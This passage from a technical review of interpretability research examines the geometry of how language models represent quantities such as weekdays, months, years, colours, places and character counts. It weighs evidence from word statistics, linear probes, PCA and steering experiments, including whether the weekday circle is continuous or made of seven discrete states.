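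Ringing could make an attention head attend to the wrong distance by giving that distance a high score. The effect is small in Haiku because attention passes its scores through softmax, a function that strongly favours the largest score.

In the five-dimensional case from the same table, a detector built like those on the clock face, but with a threshold of 0.3, is a narrow feature that responds only to its own value and the two neighbours. More generally, Modell and colleagues point out that the more dimensions a curve bends through, the more functions of the variable a later layer can compute with one weighted sum. From a straight line, the layer can compute only functions that rise or fall steadily, but adding a dimension for the square of the variable lets it compute one that peaks in the middle.

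The position features in Haiku were also more stable than dictionary features generally are. Crosscoders of three sizes learned position features with very similar tuning curves, perhaps because the start of the line gives the features a fixed point to develop from. A larger crosscoder therefore doesn't necessarily divide the curve more finely, although some features did split by line width.

Capacity alone doesn't explain why a single matrix can move points along Haiku's curve. The loops in the simulation generally have no such matrix, but Fourier curves do, because moving every point one step round the twelve-point cycle rotates the $m=1$ plane by 30 degrees and the $m=2$ plane by 60 degrees, and one matrix can do both. Haiku's curve is close to this form. Fourier components capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible,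 even though the Fourier components don't account for the features widening at higher counts. The Fourier form depends on treating every position alike, a symmetry that could come from the text itself for months and years.

### Circles from counting words

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An algorithm such as word2vec gives every word one fixed vector and learns only from which words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is

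$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that training makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximately match $M_{ij}$.

Now suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, so that January and March are related in the same way as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The months' part of $M$ then has the same structure as the twelve-point table, so its eigenvectors are again Fourier modes. The coordinates of month $j$ come in pairs,

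$$\sqrt{\lambda_m/6}\,\cos(\pi m j/6),\qquad \sqrt{\lambda_m/6}\,\sin(\pi m j/6),$$

where the eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ now depend on the text. The only difference from the earlier example is that nobody had to choose the similarities.

In English Wikipedia, the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the time between them, which gives slower waves larger amplitudes. If the association between calendar dates faded by a factor of about 2.7 every three months, the twice-yearly wave would have 56% of the yearly wave's amplitude. A plot of the two leading components therefore shows a circle, and adding the third component bends the circle into a saddle. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve whose waves don't complete a whole number of cycles.

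The researchers checked these predictions on embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The predicted shapes appear in both, with some exceptions. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others. "May" lies off the circle of months in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, which a theory with one fixed vector per word can't explain. Gemma also reads years digit by digit, which makes its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 unusually similar.

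The simplest version of the proof assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues also prove the result under a weaker assumption, but their fitted curves usually have the wrong overall scale. The frequencies and relative amplitudes do match.

The theory also explains why linear probes succeed on curved representations. A linear probe on a Fourier curve computes a weighted sum of sines and cosines, which can approximate a steadily rising quantity. The approximation improves with more components, and for a single variable such as the year, the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

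### The circle survives without the months' own statistics

The circle can form without information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of $M$ to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and computed new embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products of their vectors even came close to the deleted statistics.

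The information survives in other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that the text never has to state but that affects which words appear. Here it is the time of year, $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big],$$

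where $g$ is largest at the peak. Averaging over the year makes the association between any two words depend only on the difference between their peak times. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the seasons, and there is no need to assume it for the months in particular.

This also explains why the circle is robust. With 1,000 seasonal words, the yearly pattern spans a million entries of $M$, and deleting the relations between months changes only 144 of them. In the theory, the eigenvalues of the pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, while the effect of the deletion does not. The researchers recovered the circle from a vocabulary of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

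This recovery depends on compression. In the idealized theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would also reproduce the zeros left by the deletion, and the circle would disappear. A smaller embedding has to keep the patterns that many words share, and these patterns can fill in relations that the data no longer contain, which restores the months' positions.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from cycles to any finite group, meaning a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, and to some continuous groups, such as the rotations of a sphere. If the operations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embedding's coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of coordinates that the operations mix only among themselves.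 For shifts along a cycle, they are the sine–cosine pairs.

Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion swaps major and minor chords. The researchers counted which chords appear near each other in 371 Bach chorales. A table that is unchanged by these operations has 19 free parameters, compared with 300 for an unrestricted one, and accounted for 82% of the variation. For a table with this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor chords. The leading plane was the circle of fifths from music theory, and the chords' positions matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

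For stars and constellations, the corresponding waves are spherical harmonics, which come in sets of three, five, seven and so on. The first set places the objects on a sphere, and the others add ripples to it. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found 188 sky objects arranged on a sphere in the activations of language models. Storan and colleagues re-examined the data and also found the higher sets, in the expected order, in five of the seven models.

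The link from the sky objects back to text is much weaker. Only four of 24 astronomy books, with 131,000 tokens in total, passed a test of whether objects close together in the sky also appear close together on the page. In those four, the objects matched their true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But the researchers had selected the books for a relation to sky position, and the relation was absent from a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large. Language models may well have been trained on enough observing guides to learn the sphere this way, as the researchers suggest, but nobody has checked their training data.

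Both theories are proved for word embeddings, and applying them to language models relies on the resemblance between the two. They also don't cover families of words whose statistics lack such a symmetry, which may be most families.

### Enough room can remove the circle

Neither theory involves a network that can filter out interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential earlier study, concentrated on independent features, for which the best arrangement keeps overlaps small and uses a ReLU to remove the remaining interference. It noted that correlated features sometimes merge, but offered no general theory of correlated features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue that overlap between correlated features can help. If December and Christmas often appear in the same passage and their vectors overlap, the activation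 for one helps reconstruct the other.

They tested this with small autoencoders that compress a list of the words in a passage and then try to reconstruct the list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words lined up with the months they appear with. Overlapping representations also need less total weight. Representing 10,000 words separately and filtering out the interference requires a sum of squared weights of about 10,000, whereas an arrangement that fully exploits the correlations between words needs only about 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the second arrangement.

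In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months, and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, the autoencoder with a ReLU instead placed the features in pairs, each at opposite ends of its own axis, and used the ReLU to remove the interference within each pair. With twelve, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. An autoencoder without a ReLU kept the circular pattern until it had enough dimensions to represent everything exactly. So cyclic correlations don't guarantee a circle once a network has both spare dimensions and a way to remove interference.

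This experiment suggests how to combine the two explanations. Something has to determine which values should be similar, and the number of dimensions then determines how many waves the network can keep and how strong the ringing is. Co-occurrence in text can determine which months are similar. But no word in the text means "42 characters into the line", and Haiku's attention heads have to compute the character count. The similarities between counts more likely come from the demands of the task, especially since Chaudhari's small transformer developed its curve just as it learned to break lines. Nobody has yet derived the character-count curve from the statistics of wrapped text.

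### What distance on the curve means

If similarity in text or the needs of a task determine a curve's shape, distances along the curve might reflect how the model relates the values. Modell and colleagues give conditions under which they do. They describe a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates, and consider only the direction of each representation. They first assume that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. A cycle of values must then give a closed loop, though the loop can be badly stretched or bent.

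Their second assumption concerns only nearby values. The cosine similarity of two representations must depend on the distance $d$ between the values, in the same way everywhere on the curve, and must fall as $d$ grows. For small $d$, this means

$$\cos \approx 1-c\,d^2$$

for some positive constant $c$. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos$, so the distance itself is about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem: the length of any path on the curve is $\sqrt{2c}$ times the length of the corresponding path through the values. On the clock face, $\sqrt{2c}$ is 0.52 per hour, and twelve hours give 6.28, the circumference of a circle with radius 1.

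The theorem applies to distance along the curve, which can differ greatly from direct similarity. In the five-dimensional example, points six steps apart have a similarity of 0.11, while points four steps apart have −0.11. Ranking the values by cosine similarity would therefore make the opposite side of the cycle seem closer than it is. Measuring in short steps along the curve avoids this error.

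Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI and on 20th-century years in GPT-2 small. For dates, distance along the curve correlated with distance in the calendar at 0.97, but the fit was weaker for colours. The GPT-2 years were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. When the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, the correlation rose to 0.99.

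We should be cautious about that last result, because the researchers changed the scale after the ordinary one failed. Any smooth curve without branches has a scale on which its distances fit perfectly, which is length along the curve, so a good fit is weak evidence unless there is an independent reason for the scale. A logarithmic scale is simple and plausible, but it conflicts with exact translation symmetry, which would space all years evenly. The results for dates and colours also required projecting the embeddings to a few dimensions, and Modell and colleagues saw clear structure in the components they discarded.

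### A circle without a calculation

The months lie on a circle in a table of word embeddings, even though the table has no layers and performs no operations on its vectors. We should therefore expect a similar circle in a language model trained on the same kind of text, whether or not any later layer rotates it. Finding one is weak evidence that the model uses rotation for calendar arithmetic, such as adding three months to November.

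Word embeddings are also a useful baseline. If a language model's circle is no more regular than the one in embeddings trained on similar text, its shape is no evidence that the model has refined it for a task. If the shape changes from layer to layer, as when "May" moves back to its place on the circle, the model must be doing something that word counts alone do not explain, though it may only be resolving an ambiguous word.

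A model can also compute with a circle it inherits from its training text. Translation symmetry produces a curve that a single matrix can slide along itself, so a model with a circle of months can move through the year with little computation. Whether training makes use of this may vary by model and task.

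## Which other quantities have an ordered or curved form inside language models?

Years, ages, temperatures, letters, colours, places and the positions of stars have an ordered or curved form in at least one language model. For many of these quantities, the evidence is a plot made from one kind of prompt in one model, often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer than half of the quantities have passed a steering test.

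The shape usually follows from the quantity. Hue is cyclic, so it forms a closed loop. Age has two ends and forms an open curve. A quantity with two coordinates needs a surface, such as a sheet for positions on a map or a sphere for directions in the sky.

Magnitudes can also have uneven spacing. Number cells in monkeys follow a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. GPT-2 small compresses years in a similar way, with those in the distant past closer together.

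### The documented cases

Most of the cases come from two teams. Bhalla and colleagues wrote a template for each quantity, such as "They are 40 years old", and changed only the value. They then ran PCA on the last token's activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. To steer the model, they divided each quantity's range into five to ten bins and moved the activation in short steps from one bin's average to the next. They tracked the probabilities of a few indicative words as they did this.

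In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave the same model small problems, such as which letter comes four letters after M, or how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and he is 5 years older. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

Few of the studies measured embedding dimensions, so the table gives the fewest that each reported shape needs.

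| Quantity | Model | Shape | Intrinsic / embedding dimension | How found | Did steering change the output as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | Helix | 1 / 3 | PCA on 199 templated prompts (Bhalla and colleagues) | Yes, but tested only for the century |
| Years | Gemma 2 2B | Open, rippled curve | 1 / 3 or more | Predicted from word statistics, then PCA (Karkada and colleagues) | Not tested |
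| Years | GPT-2 small | Open curve, compressed towards the past | 1 / 2 or more | Distances along the curve (Modell and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Dates in the year | OpenAI text-embedding model | Closed loop | 1 / 2 or more | Distances along the curve (Modell and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Age, as stated | Llama-3.1-8B | Line | 1 / 1 | PCA on 99 templated prompts (Bhalla and colleagues) | Yes, from "young" to "elderly" |
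| Age, as an answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Open curve | 1 / 2 or more | Curve through averages (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Yes, through the ages in order |
| Letters | Llama-3.1-8B | Open curve | 1 / 2 or more | Curve through averages (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Yes, through the alphabet in order |
| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Line | 1 / 1 | PCA on 150 templated prompts (Bhalla and colleagues) | Yes, from "freezing" to "burning" |
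| Colour | Llama-3.1-8B | Bowl | 2 / 3 | PCA on about 900 colour codes (Bhalla and colleagues) | Yes, for hue |
| Colour | OpenAI text-embedding model | Closed loop of hues | 1 / 2 or more | Distances along the curve (Modell and colleagues) | Not tested |
| US states | Gemma 2 2B | Curved sheet | 2 / 3 or more | Predicted from word statistics, then PCA (Karkada and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Map coordinates | Llama-3.1-8B | Branching tree | Not given | PCA on about 4,000 templated prompts (Bhalla and colleagues) | Not tested |
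| Sky positions | Five of seven language models | Rippled sphere | 2 / 15 | Predicted from symmetry (Storan and colleagues) | Not tested in this analysis |
| Musical chords | ChordBERT | Two interleaved circles | 1 / 2 or more | Predicted from symmetry (Storan and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Formality and sentence length | Llama-3.1-8B | Lines | 1 / 1 | PCA on 1,000 and 5,000 text samples (Bhalla and colleagues) | Not tested |
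| Uncertainty in scientific text | Llama-3.1-8B | Ordered group of features | Not given | Features active together (Bhalla and colleagues) | Not tested |

ChordBERT is trained on sequences of chord symbols instead of words, so the evidence is about whole chords, not single pitches. Its representations of chords matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, a slightly weaker match than the simple embeddings of Bach's chorales.

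### Years

The three accounts of years in the table all place years in order, but they differ on the shape. Part of the difference may come from how models split numbers into tokens. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Llama also splits a four-digit year into more than one token, so "1967" and "1977" end in the same token. Bhalla and colleagues took their activations from that last token. If their helix makes one turn per decade, as the SAE features for final digits suggest, the turn may partly reflect how the year is written.

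Their steering test can't settle this because they tracked only the tokens from "17" to "21", which reveal the century but not the decade or the final digit. The result supports a coarse timeline that affects the output, but the finer turns of the helix remain untested. A better test would hold the century fixed, move the activation around a single turn, and check whether the last digit of the answer changes in order.

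### How a straight readout hides a curve

Before 2025, the main evidence that language models represent years and places in an ordered form came from linear probes. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2024 that a linear probe could recover the dates of events and the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. As with Haiku's character count, such a probe can work almost as well on a strongly bent curve as on a straight axis.

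Suppose that a model spaced the years from 1900 to 2020 evenly along half a circle, with 1960 in the middle. A year at angle $\theta$, between −90° and 90°, has the position $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. The best linear probe ignores the second coordinate and multiplies the first by a constant. It accounts for

$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

of the variation, with a typical error of about four years. Most researchers would call that an excellent linear representation. Yet the straight-line distance from 1900 to 2020 is 36% shorter than the path along the curve.

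The probe's errors follow a pattern that reveals the curve. The end years shift toward the middle, with 1900 predicted as 1911 and 2020 as 2009, while 1930 and 1990 shift outward to 1926 and 1994. A second check is to train a probe on a U-shaped target, such as the squared distance from 1960. No weighted sum can produce a U-shape from points on a straight line, but on the half circle $\cos\theta$ comes close.

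Real curves bend through more dimensions, which makes the probe's task even easier. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on word embeddings for 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on 60 others. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the probes fit those years perfectly, but their error on the other years rose sharply. A high score therefore means little unless it is measured on held-out values.

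### Calendars in five languages

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, March 2026) relates such probes to how well models handle dates. The researchers wrote 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Some of the questions use the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. For open models, the researchers also measured how well a linear probe could read the parts of a date.

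In English and Chinese, models with better probe scores answered more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. The correlation was 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and only 0.10 in Hausa. The probe score for the year was generally a better predictor of accuracy than the scores for the month and day, especially in English and Chinese. The month and day scores correlated with accuracy more weakly and less consistently.

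Months form a circle, which a linear probe can't fit well. Even if a model arranged the twelve months in a perfect circle, the best linear probe for the month number would have an R² of only 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but eleven apart in number. Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that models represent months and days less robustly than years therefore doesn't follow from their probe scores. A fairer test would train the probe to predict the sine and cosine of the month's angle.

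The way a model splits dates into tokens mattered more in Arabic and Hausa. In date arithmetic, heavier splitting went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.97 in Hausa compared with −0.17 in English. In a regression on 285,000 answers, splitting was a stronger predictor than the probe score in Arabic and Hausa, which have less training text, while the reverse was true in the other three languages.

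The researchers describe their analysis as correlational, so a third factor, such as better training data, could improve both the time axis and the answers. Qwen 3 14B averaged 16.8% accuracy, while the much smaller Qwen 3 4B averaged 41.5%, which suggests that something other than calendar skill, perhaps the form of the answers, affected the scores. Straightening or distorting the year axis in one model and then retesting the model would provide much stronger evidence.

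### Places on the map

A location on a map has two coordinates, so the theory of word statistics predicts that representations of places form a surface. Karkada and colleagues assumed that two US states appear together less often the further apart they are, and computed the resulting principal components for the 48 contiguous states. The leading components change gradually across the country, while later ones rise and fall more often. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B all showed similar patterns.

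The comparison is only qualitative. The researchers chose by eye the rate at which the association fades, although they found that the predicted patterns hardly depend on it. They also left out Gemma's first component, which captures the largest difference between states in these prompts, because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Geography accounted for the next largest difference.

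Linear probes need many more components for a map than for a timeline. For $D$ coordinates, the theory gives a squared error that falls with the number of components $r$ as

$$\varepsilon^2 \propto r^{-1/D}.$$

Halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for years but four times as many for places. Modell's probe results for Llama 2-7b fit this pattern, with five functions for time and 32 for place.

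Bhalla and colleagues found that location formed a branching tree in Llama-3.1-8B when they gave the model a latitude and longitude and ended the prompt with "are in the country of". The model is about to name a country at that point, so its activations may group places by country, which would put two towns on either side of a border far apart. The Gemma prompts named a state and didn't call for an answer. The two studies also used different models, so running both prompts on one model would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt. Neither team steered along its map, so we don't know whether either model uses the shape.

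### Colour

A model trained only on text gets no visual information about colour, but Modell and colleagues found a cycle of hues in OpenAI's text-embedding model, rather than an ordering by wavelength or by amounts of red, green and blue. People also see hues as a circle, in which red and violet are similar even though they are at opposite ends of the range of visible wavelengths.

Bhalla and colleagues used hex codes, which specify those three amounts in six characters. In Llama, the codes formed a paraboloid, a bowl-like surface with hue varying around it and lightness as its other dimension. The notation doesn't contain this arrangement, so the model must have learned to convert the codes. Steering the model from one hue to the next smoothly shifted its probabilities across colour words from "red" to "purple". The test varied only hue, so the role of lightness is still unknown.

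Colour descriptions written by people give a much less tidy result. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares models' similarities between descriptions with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. It uses about 8,500 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,000 fanciful ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". Agreement is scored as 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

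Across six models, the scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling towards the output. The models' similarities agreed better between languages, with scores from 0.15 to 0.7. The researchers conclude that the models learn a shared geometry of colour language, which is only weakly related to colour perception.

The bowl may still be real, because the comparison used the whole activation, and a name like "Garden's darkest night" contains information about gardens and night as well as a colour. A colour surface in three dimensions could be intact even if thousands of other dimensions dominate the similarities. Probes did classify colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers where the match was best. The two results are compatible if colour is arranged in an orderly way in the activations but accounts for little of how the models represent ordinary colour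 names.

### When the prompt makes the shape

The colour results illustrate a general objection to templates. If 150 prompts differ only in the temperature, almost all the variation between their activations must come from the temperature, so the main PCA components mostly reflect it. The plot then shows how the model represents temperature when nothing else changes, which rarely happens in real text.

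A template can also lead researchers to mislabel the quantity. Ages and temperatures both form lines in Llama, and both templates vary a number. The model may have one line for the size of numbers and use it in both. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a larger number in a sentence about the weather would make "hot" more likely anyway. Researchers could test this by putting the same numbers into sentences about ages, temperatures and page counts and checking whether a direction fitted to one kind of sentence works in the others.

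There is good evidence against the claim that templates create the order itself. Months, years and states have similar shapes in word embeddings, which involve no prompts. The lines for formality and sentence length came from varied text, and the feature groups for temperature, colour and scientific uncertainty came from an SAE trained on general text. But these results don't show how much of a model's activity on ordinary text the curves explain. Measuring that requires prompts with varied wording in which other quantities change independently, then fitting a curve to some wordings and testing it on the rest.

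### When PCA makes the arc

PCA can also draw a neat arc from data that have no low-dimensional curve at all. Suppose that each year's average activation equals the previous year's plus a step of fixed length in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every step is perpendicular to all the others, so the path needs a new dimension for each year. Yet the first principal component follows half a cosine wave across the range, the second a full wave, and so on. Component $k$ holds a share

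$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A plot of the first two is a smooth parabola.

Six components would capture 91% of the variance of a random drift, only slightly less than the 95% they capture for Haiku's character counts. The main evidence for Haiku's curve is therefore the experiments that changed the count within those six dimensions. For the open models that T-Tech tested, three components usually captured 94% to 98% of the variance, well above the 83% expected from a random drift.

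The arc formed by calendar years isn't exactly an artefact either. In the theory of word statistics, the association between two years fades exponentially with the time between them, and a random drift with a weak pull towards the centre has the same pattern of similarities. The arc therefore shows that nearby years are more similar than distant ones, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has a two-dimensional time curve.

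One control is to check the order in the full activation space instead of on the plot. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of weekdays, searched the 360 possible closed tours through the seven daily averages for the shortest one. It followed calendar order for every curve fitted. This is good evidence of order, but a random drift from Monday to Sunday would produce the same result. The loop closes only if Sunday is about as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. In a random drift, Sunday would be about 2.4 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is.

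Measuring distance along a fitted curve doesn't solve the problem. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. Along the fitted curves, the two correlated at 0.999 for both letters and ages. But if both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order, the distance from any letter grows along both curves as you move further through the alphabet. The correlation would be close to 1 even for letters scattered at random, provided the steps between neighboring letters were of similar length.

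Straight-line distances between activations are more informative here, because scattered letters would give a correlation near zero, while a random drift would give one of about 0.97. The measured correlations were 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The researchers attribute the gap to curvature, but large differences unrelated to order, such as the final digits of the ages, could also lower the correlation. Telling a curve from an ordered scatter requires testing the positions between the averages.

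## Are the points between Monday and Tuesday real?

The weekday circle is the standard example of a curved representation in a language model. The averages for the seven days lie in calendar order, which could mean either that every position on the circle has its own meaning or that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Steering along the circle gave smooth results, which seemed to favour a continuous circle. Later tests, which intervened earlier in the model and used text that ought to fall between two days, favour seven separate states.

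### Circles that affect the answer

After finding the weekday and month circles among SAE features, Engels and colleagues looked for tasks in which models use them. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each starting day with durations of one to seven days gives 49 weekday prompts, and pairing each starting month with durations of one to twelve months gives 144 month prompts.

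| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 scores about as well as guessing would, even though it has clear circles for both weekdays and months. So a model can have a circle and be unable to calculate with it. Llama and Mistral failed when the researchers posed the same problems as bare arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

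To find out whether Llama and Mistral use their circles, the researchers fitted a linear map from the five largest principal components to a perfect circle, with the days about 51 degrees apart. They then moved the activation on the day's token to a different day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

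At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane the researchers found by clustering SAE features worked nearly as well as the fitted circle. The new answer beat the old one by an average of 2.01 logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted circle. When the researchers used the same two planes at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect, while the SAE plane still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 logits. The SAE plane is apparently more stable across layers than a plane fitted to one layer.

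Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to 100 angles, at distances of up to twice the circle's radius from its centre, and recorded Mistral's top answer each time. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which is good evidence that the model uses the angle to determine the day. But top answers can't show what happens between days, because a continuous representation and a set of seven discrete states would both divide the plane into seven wedges.

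The researchers themselves questioned continuity, noting that the weekdays cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbouring days. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

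The plot compares two phrases per day, which establishes the direction of the shift but not that the positions between days correspond to particular times. It is therefore too limited to support the research institute IAIFI's conclusion, in its summary of this work, that the model treats time as "a smooth, analog quantity". The researchers also did not test whether the shift changes the model's predictions.

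### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues made the strongest case for following the curve. They studied weekdays, months, letters and ages in the same way, by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They took the activations from layer 28 of 32 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The curve they fitted was a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through a set of points.

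They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$ is

$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert.$$

The seven lists form a circle because the model leaves a little probability on the days next to the answer. When the answer is Friday, for example, Thursday and Saturday get more of the remaining probability than Monday does. If the model put all its probability on the answer each time, all seven lists would be exactly 1 apart and have no order.

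Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When the researchers instead measured straight-line distances between activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. If both curves were perfect circles, straight-line distances across one would still correlate with distances around the other at about 0.98. So for months, at least one of the curves must be far from a flat, even circle.

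These correlations provide little evidence about continuity, because the researchers took the points between the averages from the two fitted splines, not from activations or outputs the model produced. As with letters and ages, a shared order is enough to produce a high correlation.

In the steering experiment, the researchers moved the model's activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, an effect that Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words had a higher combined probability than any single day.

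A perfect circle of seven days shows why. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where the activation hardly favours any day. About 36% of the line is nearest in angle to Monday and another 36% to Thursday, leaving only 14% each for Tuesday and Wednesday. In the Tuesday and Wednesday parts, the line stays within 36% of the circle's radius from the centre. The curved path stays at full radius, and a third of its length is nearest to Tuesday and another third to Wednesday.

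The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without steering. The scores were 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. The comparison was not quite even, because curved steering changed only 64 dimensions and left the rest of the prompt's activation in place, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average. Some of the unrelated words may have come from that difference.

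Comparing the spline with a path of straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, would also help to separate the effect of order from that of curvature. On a perfect circle, the middle of each segment is only 10% closer to the centre than the curve is. If the straight path did as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through the right days in the right order, and the exact shape between them would matter little.

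Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path through the outputs, such as a gradual shift from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.75 versus 0.32 for months). So activations that produce a mixture of Thursday and Friday exist, and they lie near the curve. But an optimizer found them, and the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text ever produces them.

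### Seven flat stretches

Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim tested continuity directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, a preprint from October 2026. They used the same kind of spline but steered much earlier in the model. Their main prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation on the weekday token at layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop, mostly at layer 28.

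They avoided calendar questions at first because these force the model to choose a day. The seven weekdays receive 74% of the next-token probability after the earlier study's questions, but only 2% after the ordinary sentences.

For a sentence about day $s$, the researchers replaced the activation $a$ with

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the average for that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the spline. This has the same form as the substitution of character counts in Haiku, except that $u$ can also lie between two observed values.

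As the researchers moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near a weekday, then changed quickly in the gap before the next one. This contrast grew in later layers, so it can't come only from the final conversion into words. When the researchers steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed smoothly.

They then measured sensitivity at many points on and around the ring by computing the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the layer-28 activation changes when each coordinate of the layer-2 activation moves slightly. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary inputs often lie in regions where small changes have little effect, separated by more sensitive boundaries. Llama had seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day of the week, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

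The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days. A model that treated all positions on the ring alike would score 1.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

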